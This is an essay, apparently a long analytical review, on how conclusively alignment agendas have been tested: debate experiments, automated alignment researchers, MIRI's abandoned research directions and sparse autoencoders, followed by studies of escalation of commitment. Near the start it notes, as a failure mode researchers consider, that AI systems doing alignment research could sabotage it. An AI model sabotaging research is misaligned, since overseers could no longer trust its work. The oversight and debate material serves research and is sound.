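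This study gives good evidence that AI systems can do alignment research on problems with a clear score. The agenda also needs people to be able to check such research well enough, but the study gives little evidence about that because benchmarks did most of the checking. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways the agenda could fail. AI systems could sabotage the research, the research could visibly fail to find a solution, or it could produce a convincing solution with serious mistakes that nobody notices. They concentrate on the third, and a study that uses ready-made benchmarks can't show how often it would happen on problems without them.

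The models were the main thing that changed between 2023 and 2026. Chen and colleagues put the price of running one agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the chips for training. That is a tiny fraction of what OpenAI had promised its team. Companies spent enormous sums building the newer models, but they would have done so even without an alignment agenda. A team that waited three years could have tested whether AI systems can do alignment research for a few thousand dollars, and the result would have been clearer than any team could have obtained in 2023 with a fifth of OpenAI's chips.

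### AI safety via debate

Researchers have tested debate mostly in small studies. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue over the answer to a question while a person, who might be unable to answer it alone, decides who won. Their core claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the honest side has an advantage when both debaters are skilled, and a person can supervise systems that know far more than she does.

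No language model in 2018 could argue well about anything difficult, so "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits for its experiment. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a dishonest one took turns revealing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The result was encouraging, but a debater can mislead a judge with arguments in ways that it can't by revealing pixels.

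Researchers then used people as debaters, the kind of stand-in that Steinhardt recommends. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who had read a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole text, then tried to answer the question. The arguments didn't help them, but passages that a person had picked out from the text did.

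An obvious reply was that one argument on each side isn't a debate. So Parrish and another group of colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them. The second paper clearly concluded that debate isn't a helpful format for questions of this kind.

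About a year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on that conclusion. It used questions from the same collection but had skilled human debaters argue at greater length. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert who argued for a wrong answer half the time. Parrish and colleagues had compared judges with and without arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared two ways of arguing. The later result therefore doesn't directly contradict the earlier ones, but it made them a much weaker reason to dismiss debate.

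Michael and colleagues also traced 46% of judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer as debaters improve. When judges consulted a single expert instead, 52% of their errors came from the expert hiding relevant evidence, which should become more common as experts improve. The researchers also tried AI debaters, which were less skilled than the people. Comparing the two groups also suggested that more skill makes debate work better and consulting a single expert work worse.

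By 2024 language models could replace the human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models debate about a text that the judge couldn't see. Human judges were 88% accurate with a debate and 60% accurate without one. Weaker AI judges were 76% accurate with a debate and 48% accurate without one. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

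Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed on most other kinds of task. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier work had suggested.

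Supporters of debate blamed the failures of 2022 on debates that were too short and debaters who were too weak. This explanation implied that judges should do better as debaters improved, and later experiments supported that prediction, strongly in one study and modestly in another. By Lakatos's standard, the revision was therefore progressive, at least for reading tasks, rather than an excuse that could rescue any agenda. Supporters have no such record for mathematics or coding, where they would need a new prediction before they could blame weak debaters again.

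Theoretical work has found an obstacle that better debaters may not remove. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into a long chain of steps and hide a mistake in one of them. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents rules under which an honest debater can win without doing much more computation than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that an argument is stable enough when someone's estimates are slightly off, and experiments are needed to test whether real arguments meet this assumption.

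In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. At a fixed gap in ability, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three. Even in debate, an overseer that fails almost half the time is no basis for trusting a dangerous system, and the success rate fell further as the gap widened.

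Part of the ambiguity in 2022 came from poor design, since longer debates between more skilled people were possible at the time. Resolving the rest required models that could argue well. A laboratory that had put all its staff on debate in 2018 could have run better experiments with people and might have reached the 2023 result a few years sooner. But it couldn't have found out whether AI debaters follow the same pattern, because no AI could yet debate well enough to test this.

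### What more effort would have bought

Suppose an attempt succeeds only if its core claim is true, the team puts in enough effort, the design is sound and the technology is good enough. If the last three are independent, the attempt's power is the product of their probabilities. The table uses invented numbers to show how an observer who initially gives the claim a probability of 0.30 should respond to a failure, and why the cause of the failure matters so much.

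| Enough effort | Sound design | Good enough technology | Power | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

While the necessary technology is missing, more than doubling the chance of enough effort barely raises the chance of a conclusive test. The Superalignment team was probably in this situation, as was anyone who wanted to test AI debaters in 2018. Once the technology exists, effort and design both matter a great deal. Redwood's experience suggests that even a well-funded team can waste its money on a bad design.

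These histories support the claim that limited attempts often end in ambiguity, but they can't show how often, because people write long retrospectives about ambitious projects that disappointed them and seldom write about small checks that ended a bad idea within two weeks. The weak-to-strong experiments and the automated researchers were also limited attempts, but both gave fairly clear answers to narrow questions, on far smaller budgets than full commitment would require. The larger claims stayed open. Of the three agendas, only Superalignment stalled mainly because an organisation withheld resources it could have given.

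## What concentrated attempts have shown

If alignment research usually fails to get answers because too little effort goes into it, a team that devotes most of its resources to one idea for several years should get a clear answer. Two efforts come close to that description. From 2017 to 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made a new set of research directions its main project. In 2023 and 2024, much of the interpretability field, including Google DeepMind's team, worked on a tool called the sparse autoencoder. Both efforts disappointed the people involved, but outsiders can learn far more from the second.

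### MIRI's new directions

MIRI began in 2000 as an attempt to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI switched to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on theoretical work about how ideal agents should reason. In 2017 it started work that involved much more engineering.

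Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent. A program starts with a network of random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well, so nobody designs the resulting mechanism. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation that would let people build a capable AI whose thinking they could follow. In a year-end update, MIRI (2020) wrote that it had been looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for parts of cognition that could be transparent, while also experimenting on some specific alignment problems. The core claim was roughly that such foundations exist and that people could find and use them in time.

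MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. The new directions had been its largest focus for several years, though it also ran many other programmes, so its commitment to them was heavy but not total. MIRI kept most of its research private by default and warned readers that its published work was unrepresentative of the rest.

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new directions, but also disappointment at the concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether it had failed because of MIRI's implementation, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory.

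Those are nearly the same explanations that any failed alignment project leaves open. Poor implementation is an execution failure, a difficult domain may need more effort or better technology, and a flawed theory probably means a false core claim. Soares had access to everything the project had produced, and after about three years he couldn't choose between them. Suppose, for illustration, that he thought the three equally likely and that only one could be right. He would then still give the theory a two-thirds chance of being sound. Someone who began at 80% and thought the attempt had a power of 0.5 would also end at two-thirds, which is a small change for three years' work.

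Soares cited time pressure as part of the reason for stopping. MIRI expected very capable AI fairly soon and thought alignment was very hard, so a project that moved too slowly was not worth continuing even if it might eventually have worked. This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it makes the decision to stop weaker evidence that the idea was wrong. If an idea needs 30 years and the world has ten, a team should drop it whether or not its core claim is true.

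During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in quieter places. MIRI reported that they got feedback sooner, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most, and changed course more often as a result. It called the move away from the 2017 directions the biggest of these changes. So the team may have reached its conclusion because it changed how it worked in the final year, not because it had put in enough effort.

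Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI kept supporting the 2017 programme on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan. In 2023 it chose a different kind of plan, which put an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI first, public communication in support of that second, and research third. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and politicians had been more receptive to their warnings than they expected. None of this depended on finding out which of Soares's three explanations was right.

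### What outsiders can learn from private work

Soares's statement is credible within its scope. He was admitting in front of donors that a project he had been excited about had failed, and any bias would have discouraged him from saying so.

An outsider can't see the code, the experiments or the goals the team set itself. She therefore can't estimate the attempt's power or know how far its failure should lower her credence in the core claim, and two reasonable people may reach very different answers. Lakatos's criterion doesn't help either, because it requires predictions that other people can check.

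Privacy also weakened the favourable report of 2019. Readers had no way to find out what the "steady progress" consisted of, and twelve months later MIRI's leaders had given up on the project. Another team that tries the same idea may repeat the same mistakes. MIRI could have had good reasons for secrecy, since a new foundation for AI might help people build dangerous systems as well as safe ones. But because of that secrecy, the rest of the field learned little from several years of concentrated work except that two people no longer believed in it enough to continue.

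### A tool for reading a network

Interpretability researchers did their concentrated work in public. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, in a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. People would like to tell from this list which concepts the model is using, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

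According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network stores many more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept gets its own pattern across the whole list, and the list at any moment is a sum of a few such patterns:

activity = a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + a₃ × pattern₃ + …

Nearly all the amounts (a₁, a₂ and so on) are zero, because any one sentence involves only a few of the concepts a model represents.

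A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the patterns. Its first half, the encoder, turns the 2,304 numbers into a much longer list, perhaps 73,728 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, has one pattern for each entry in the long list and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activity. In the simplest design, training tries to minimise

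loss = reconstruction error + λ × total size of the active entries

where λ sets the penalty for using more entries. Other designs just keep the largest few. Each entry is called a feature, and the hope is that each feature stands for one concept. To find out which, researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common.

Early on, researchers found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, which produced a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer. Google DeepMind's researchers took up the method because they thought it might make any activity in any network readable, which would have made much of interpretability far easier.

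Many other researchers also worked on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Laboratories scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and others publicly released large collections of trained autoencoders. The method had a large share of the field's attention for more than a year, though no single organisation committed fully to it.

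For much of that time researchers compared designs by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activity with a given number of features. Newer designs scored better, but Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had been improving this score without knowing what it meant. The team judged in hindsight that, despite having plenty of staff and computing power, it had not learned much "either way" in the first six months about whether the method could do what the team wanted.

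### DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a different kind of experiment. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible, or at least come close to the best existing method on a useful task. They chose the task of detecting when a user wants to do harm.

The usual tool for detecting harmful prompts is a linear probe. Researchers record the network's raw activity as a list of numbers for many harmful and harmless prompts, then find a weight for each number so that the weighted total is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. A linear probe takes little compute but doesn't explain anything. The team's alternative was a probe that used only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful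 concepts should have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in its training data than one that can use thousands of numbers.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful ones used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, such as asking it to play a character. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting the words in it. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training data.

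The linear probe's score, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single feature couldn't even fit the training data. A probe that used around 20 features did well on familiar prompts but was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

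Smith and colleagues then checked whether their setup might have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations, so the team retrained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, or adding prompts like those in the test to the training data, made no clear difference. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored about 0.04 or 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activity, so the reconstruction had evidently lost some of the information about harmful intent.

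The autoencoders did have one success. The team looked at which of their features best separated the two groups of training prompts and noticed that only the harmless group contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by spotting question marks. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed.

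### How much one failure proved

Smith and colleagues drew cautious conclusions. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't have helped. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly, or it may have represented accidental patterns as neatly as meaningful ones. Better training might fix some of these problems but not others, and the team wrote that fundamental and fixable flaws are extremely hard to tell apart. They were no longer even sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

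That last doubt left open whether a good autoencoder needed to pass this test at all, so the team didn't treat any single negative result as strong evidence. It changed its mind because other groups had also found autoencoders worse than simpler methods at other kinds of detection, at steering a model's behaviour and at removing dangerous knowledge.

Some invented numbers show how this can be reasonable. Suppose good autoencoders would win a contest like this one 40% of the time, and poor ones 5% of the time. A single loss then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and lowers an observer's credence that the autoencoders are good from 0.30 to 0.21. Four independent losses would lower it to 0.06. The real losses weren't fully independent, because some of the studies used the same published collection of autoencoders, and a flaw in that collection would have affected all of those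 studies. The right figure is therefore between 0.06 and 0.21.

The team stopped prioritizing autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It didn't call them useless, and said it might return to them if someone found a promising way to fix their main problems. The evidence was good enough to decide whether the tool was worth the effort, but the team left open the harder question of whether a network's activity really is made of readable concepts.

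### Stronger competitors

The largest of the parallel studies shows how much a result can depend on what the researchers compare it with. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. They focused on conditions where meaningful features should help most: very few examples, far more of one answer than the other, wrong training labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

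Kantamneni and colleagues also made the comparison realistic. An experimenter who tries dozens of autoencoders and reports whichever did best on the final test can easily mistake luck for a real advantage, so they tested whether someone who already had five standard methods would gain anything by adding autoencoders, if she had to choose a method for each task before seeing the final test results. With plenty of data, she would have chosen the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average result would have been slightly worse. Her average wouldn't have improved in the harder conditions either.

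One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, but it did not activate when the researchers translated those sentences into French. The feature had appeared to represent the concept of a living room, but it was closer to a detector for the two English words.

Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why they couldn't reproduce it. Anthropic had used a single dataset, and its autoencoder probe had used every word of a prompt, whereas their own probes used only the last. When they gave the autoencoder the whole prompt, its win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt, the autoencoder's win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of its apparent advantage had come from comparing it with weak probes.

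They found the same thing in their own work. One autoencoder feature helped them discover that a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. Another showed that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same problems, though both discoveries had at first looked like successes for autoencoders.

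Kantamneni and colleagues ran the same tasks with all eight designs, which gives a rough measure of how far the method had progressed in 14 months. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual autoencoders. A supporter can still say that autoencoders lost because the method was young, but after this comparison she has to explain why 14 months of work barely improved the results.

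Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind test and the study of 113 tasks, had a stake in the opposite outcome because between them they had helped to invent four of the eight designs. Despite their commitment, they ran a fair test of their own tool and published the result. This is only one case, and they had other projects to move to, so it doesn't show how committed researchers usually behave.

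### Autoencoders with random parts

If sparse autoencoders find a network's real concepts, an autoencoder that is prevented from learning properly should do much worse than one trained normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

The researchers first made synthetic data so that they would know the right answer. They invented 3,200 patterns, each 100 numbers long, and added together about 20 of them at a time. Some patterns appeared often and most appeared rarely, as seems to happen in real networks. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs on the sums. On the field's favourite measure, how well an autoencoder rebuilds the data, all four scored about the same, accounting for roughly 71% of the variation. But three of them had found only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, nearly all of them common ones, while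 the fourth had found 43%.

Next they trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. In the mildest version, each of the decoder's patterns started at random and had to stay fairly close to where it began. On a test of how well a language model could describe the features, this version scored 0.87 and a normal autoencoder scored 0.90. The restricted version scored 0.69 to the normal one's 0.72 on picking out concepts, and 0.73 to 0.72 on changing one fact in a model without disturbing others.

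This is limited evidence, because "fairly close" allowed each pattern to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning, and the encoder could learn freely. When the researchers froze the decoder or the encoder completely, the scores on changing facts fell to around 0.6, and the autoencoders rebuilt the network's activity much less accurately. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that a completely random substitute scored well below real autoencoders on all six benchmarks it was tried on. But it still reached about 0.74 on the tests of picking out concepts, high enough that someone reading carelessly could mistake it for a weak but working autoencoder.

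So the standard tests can detect pure noise, but they don't reliably distinguish a good autoencoder from a badly hobbled one. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. If normal and hobbled autoencoders get nearly the same score, a high score is weak evidence that the normal one has found real concepts, and researchers had less reason for their early optimism than they thought. But a small improvement on such a test is equally weak evidence that the method has stopped improving.

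### A new prediction or a rescue?

Supporters of a disappointing method often find that it is good for something else. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, that autoencoders do badly when people already know which concept they want, and well when they don't. Detecting harmful intent starts from a known concept, whereas someone studying what makes readers click on a headline is still trying to find the concept.

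They explain the difference by noting that an autoencoder's version of a network's activity contains less information than the original, so a method that works on the original has an advantage when the target is known. But an autoencoder, unlike a linear probe, can produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of. An unreliable feature also matters less when looking for new concepts. Once a feature has led researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can check the headlines and no longer need the feature.

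The evidence cited for autoencoders is reasonably good. In one study, researchers used them to generate hypotheses about what predicts a headline's popularity or a congressional speaker's party. More of these hypotheses held up statistically than those from several other methods, including asking a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. In another study, Anthropic's researchers used a method closely related to autoencoders to examine a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line. The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and further experiments supported this.

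By Lakatos's criterion, these results count little in favor of the new account, because Peng and colleagues drew their distinction to fit failures and successes that were already known. Movva had also led the study of headlines, so he was partly defending his own method. But the idea wasn't invented as an excuse, since people had hoped from early on that autoencoders would find things nobody was looking for, and DeepMind's team named discovery as a remaining use when it announced its negative results.

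If the distinction is right, autoencoders should beat good alternatives on new problems where nobody knows the concept in advance, but usually not on problems where the concept is known. Peng and colleagues hedge the second prediction, though. They mention increasingly positive results with known concepts and don't want to rule out more. If autoencoders may succeed on either kind of problem, only a string of failures at discovery would count against the account. Kantamneni and colleagues could find an unsuspected flaw in a dataset with ordinary probes, which is already awkward for the account because finding such a flaw is a kind of discovery. However, DeepMind's team doubted that it would have noticed its own problem without autoencoders, short of reading through the data by hand.

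Whether this is progress depends on which claim it is meant to defend. It looks like progress so far as an account of what the tool is good for, and a fair contest on problems chosen beforehand could confirm or refute that account. It would be a rescue rather than progress if it were meant to defend the original hope that features would correspond to the concepts a network really uses. A tool for suggesting ideas doesn't need that to be true, because people check the ideas afterwards, and even an autoencoder with half-random features might suggest good ones. Peng and colleagues have made a case for keeping the tool, but that case would hold even if the core claim behind the tool were false.

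### What DeepMind and Gao still disagree about

Disappointment with autoencoders helped turn DeepMind's team away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Leo Gao at OpenAI, who had developed one of the eight designs, did not draw the same conclusion. Both sides know the same results but disagree about what should count as progress.

DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work like any other work, by whether it helps with tasks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao instead wants to measure understanding directly. For example, researchers could explain in writing when each feature is active, have a program predict the feature's activity from the explanation alone, and replace the real activity with the predictions. The network would still work only if the explanations captured most of what matters, so explanations that merely sound good would fail.

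Each measure can miss what the other detects. A method such as linear probing might win on every task without anyone understanding how the network works. A team could also explain a tiny network perfectly and still have nothing that helps with a large one. DeepMind's researchers exclude toy models and very small language models when looking for a promising setting, because they worry about studying quirks that won't carry over. Gao's best evidence comes from small networks that his team trained to be readable. He reports that someone can often fully understand one of their circuits in a day, but that neurons picked at random from the same networks are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

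Some error remained however large the autoencoders became, and DeepMind's researchers saw no sign of it going away. Larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had left unexplained. The researchers suspect that networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If they are right, people can learn useful things from the clear part but will never finish explaining the rest. Self-repair is another obstacle. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts sometimes compensate, making the experiment's result misleading.

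Gao can reply that this is evidence against only one method. His newer work trains networks with few connections instead of trying to untangle ordinary ones, and he guesses that people could extend it to existing models. He also thinks few researchers want to write papers that use stricter tests, because a stricter test makes the same finding look less impressive. He proposes that the field value rigour more. Until it does, progress on strict measures may be slow partly because few people are trying.

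The commenter on Gao's post who thought nobody could fully understand an AI system also saw a problem with aiming for less. If a supporter wants only more reliable explanations than pragmatic methods give, it is no longer obvious what makes her project the ambitious one. This lower goal would also make the core claim harder to test, because nobody has said how much more reliable the explanations would have to be.

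Newer findings haven't settled the question. Nick Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main meaning would, if it holds up, make neurons look easier to interpret than either side assumed, but it doesn't explain how they work together. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) warns in its subtitle that an autoencoder can work well even if its features aren't reproducible. Features that change from one training run to the next are unlikely to be the network's own building blocks.

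Each side has described something that would impress it. DeepMind's team would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked on an important task, whatever theory it came from. Gao hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1. Neither has described a result that would make it give up, such as a certain number of years without such a success.

### What made the difference

Money and staff can't explain why the autoencoder results were so much easier to interpret than MIRI's. Both efforts had enough of each to run for more than a year, and DeepMind's team was well resourced in the months when it learned least. The team's decisive experiment needed a few thousand prompts and a simple competing method. Korznikov and colleagues could train each autoencoder in about 12 hours on a single chip.

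The autoencoder result was conclusive mainly because it included a comparison with a competing method. Detecting harmful prompts fairly well would look like a success if a simpler method didn't detect nearly all of them. MIRI had no obvious competitor to measure itself against, because it was trying to build something that didn't exist yet. That isn't MIRI's fault, but it does mean that the most original agendas may be the hardest to test, however much a team commits to them.

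Publication let others find mistakes the original researchers had missed. Kantamneni and colleagues could work out why Anthropic had seen an advantage because Anthropic had described its method. Anyone who thinks DeepMind's test was unfair can propose a better one. By contrast, nobody outside MIRI can tell whether its project failed for a reason another team could fix.

A deadline gave MIRI a reason to stop the project based on a disappointing trend instead of waiting for proof. Stopping frees people for other work, but the deadline didn't help anyone understand why the project was failing.

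DeepMind's small test revealed the autoencoders' failure, but the field's heavy commitment to them made that result more convincing. A linear probe and the first autoencoders both existed in late 2023, so someone could have run the same experiment more than a year earlier. Supporters would then have replied, with some justification, that the method was a few weeks old and would soon improve. By March 2025 the field had tried eight designs and trained autoencoders on some of the largest models in the world, which made that reply much less convincing. Even then, the result showed only that these autoencoders, at this stage, were not worth so large a share of the field's effort. Researchers still don't know whether anyone can take a neural network apart into pieces that people understand.

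## How strongly commitment biases judgement

Committed researchers sometimes report findings against their own side. Redwood, for example, corrected its first report for being too positive. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, and the closest measurements come from studies of business students, cancer drugs and biomedical scientists.

### Staw's students

Much of the research on escalation of commitment goes back to Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played an executive deciding how to spend a company's research money. Some students made the first funding decision, while others took over after somebody else had made it. In each group, some learned that the decision had turned out well and others that it had turned out badly. The students then decided how much more money to put into the same choice. Those who had made the first decision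 themselves and seen it go badly committed the most.

The design helps to separate self-justification from good sense. An executive may have a sound reason to give more money to a struggling division, such as that the division can't recover without it. But the students who inherited the bad decision had the same reason, so it can't explain why the students who had made the decision gave more. Staw also needed the groups whose first decision had turned out well, to test whether students gave more simply because they liked the option they had picked. If so, they should also have given more than the others after good news.

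Later attempts to repeat the experiment have given weaker results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed replication from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022, though the second verdict comes from the paper's abstract. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found "partial support" for Staw's result. A failed replication is only as informative as its statistical power allows, so these results don't refute Staw. But they make it unsafe to assume that anyone who chose a failing project will invest more in it.

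Personal responsibility is only one of the causes of escalation that researchers have studied. In his review *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) described the causes as "complex and often conflicting", and pointed out that people who have suffered a setback can often recover their losses by committing more. Three decades later, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* that researchers had proposed many explanations and causes but had made little effort to compare them systematically. They did so with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

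Sunk costs, the money and time that people have already spent and can't get back, also bias judgement. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. Full commitment to an agenda creates large sunk costs almost by definition. A laboratory can replace the leader who chose the agenda, but her successor will still know how much the laboratory has spent on it. That may be one reason why *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) found only conditional support for taking later decisions away from the person who made the first one.

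People may also persist because they have learned to expect setbacks. In the experiment behind *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment*, participants invested in a stock. During the first phase, some saw losses and returns in an irregular order, some in a regular pattern, and some saw only returns. Then the stock lost money continuously. Only the participants who had seen the irregular sequence invested more and persisted.

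Holding a stock through a run of losses isn't obviously irrational. If a stock loses money half the time at random, five losses in a row will happen by chance about 3% of the time, and an investor with a long history will have seen such runs before. Someone who has only seen gains can tell after a loss or two that something has changed. Alignment teams mostly get irregular feedback, where a method works on one model, fails on the next and half works on a third. So a team could be very slow to give up without any wish to protect its agenda, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it had such a wish.

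It's unclear whether professional researchers would be more or less biased than Staw's students. The students had little to lose except some pride, while an alignment researcher may have spent five years on her agenda. But she also knows the subject, has colleagues who will criticise her and may care about a reputation for candour. The experimenter also told the students whether their outcome was good or bad, whereas an alignment team has to decide that for itself. Bias could affect that decision too, which Staw's experiment didn't test.

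### Firms with only one drug

Drug companies make the same kind of decision with real money. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded firms began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. Of these, 139 belonged to established firms, most of which had drugs on the market and many more in development. The other 96 belonged to early-stage firms, which had annual revenues of at most $30 million and typically one or two drugs in development.

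A new drug goes through three phases of trials in the United States. Phase I usually has fewer than 30 patients and tests mainly whether the drug is safe. Phase II has up to a few hundred patients and also tests whether the drug works. Phase III may have thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases. After each phase, the firm decides whether to pay for the next.

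Suppose that p is the probability that a Phase II trial succeeds, X is what the drug will be worth if it does, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the firm could get for the drug by selling it now. The shareholders want the firm to go ahead if

p × X − I ≥ A

A manager may have reasons of her own to continue. If she drops the firm's only drug, the firm may close, or she may have to start again on a drug she knows nothing about. Let m be what continuing is worth to her personally. She will go ahead if

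p × X − I + m ≥ A

With invented values of $100 million for X, $20 million for I and zero for A, the shareholders should want a trial only if its chance of success is at least 20%. If m is $10 million, the manager will run any trial with at least a 10% chance. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that m could also stand for over-optimism, so their model covers a manager who sincerely overrates her drug as well as one who is protecting her job.

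Decision-makers in an established firm have many drugs to choose from and no special reason to favour any of them. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected early-stage firms to move more drugs into Phase II and to do worse there. They also expected a shortage of cash to restrain these firms, because managers who need to raise money for a trial must first persuade investors that it is worth running. The results matched these predictions. The table divides the early-stage firms by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

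| | Established firms | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The early-stage firms' drugs also worked less well. Tumours shrank in about 12% of patients in the established firms' Phase II trials, compared with 6% in the early-stage firms' trials and 4% in trials by early-stage firms with more cash. Regulators eventually approved 29% of the established firms' drugs that entered Phase II within two years, compared with 8.5% of the early-stage firms' drugs that did so.

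Of the cases that have been measured, an early-stage drug firm is the most similar to an alignment organisation built on one agenda. Its staff know the project best, their careers depend on it, and they decide whether the evidence is good enough to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein remark that clinical trials don't really succeed or fail, because the results are often hard to interpret and reasonable people disagree about them.

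### What else could explain the drug results

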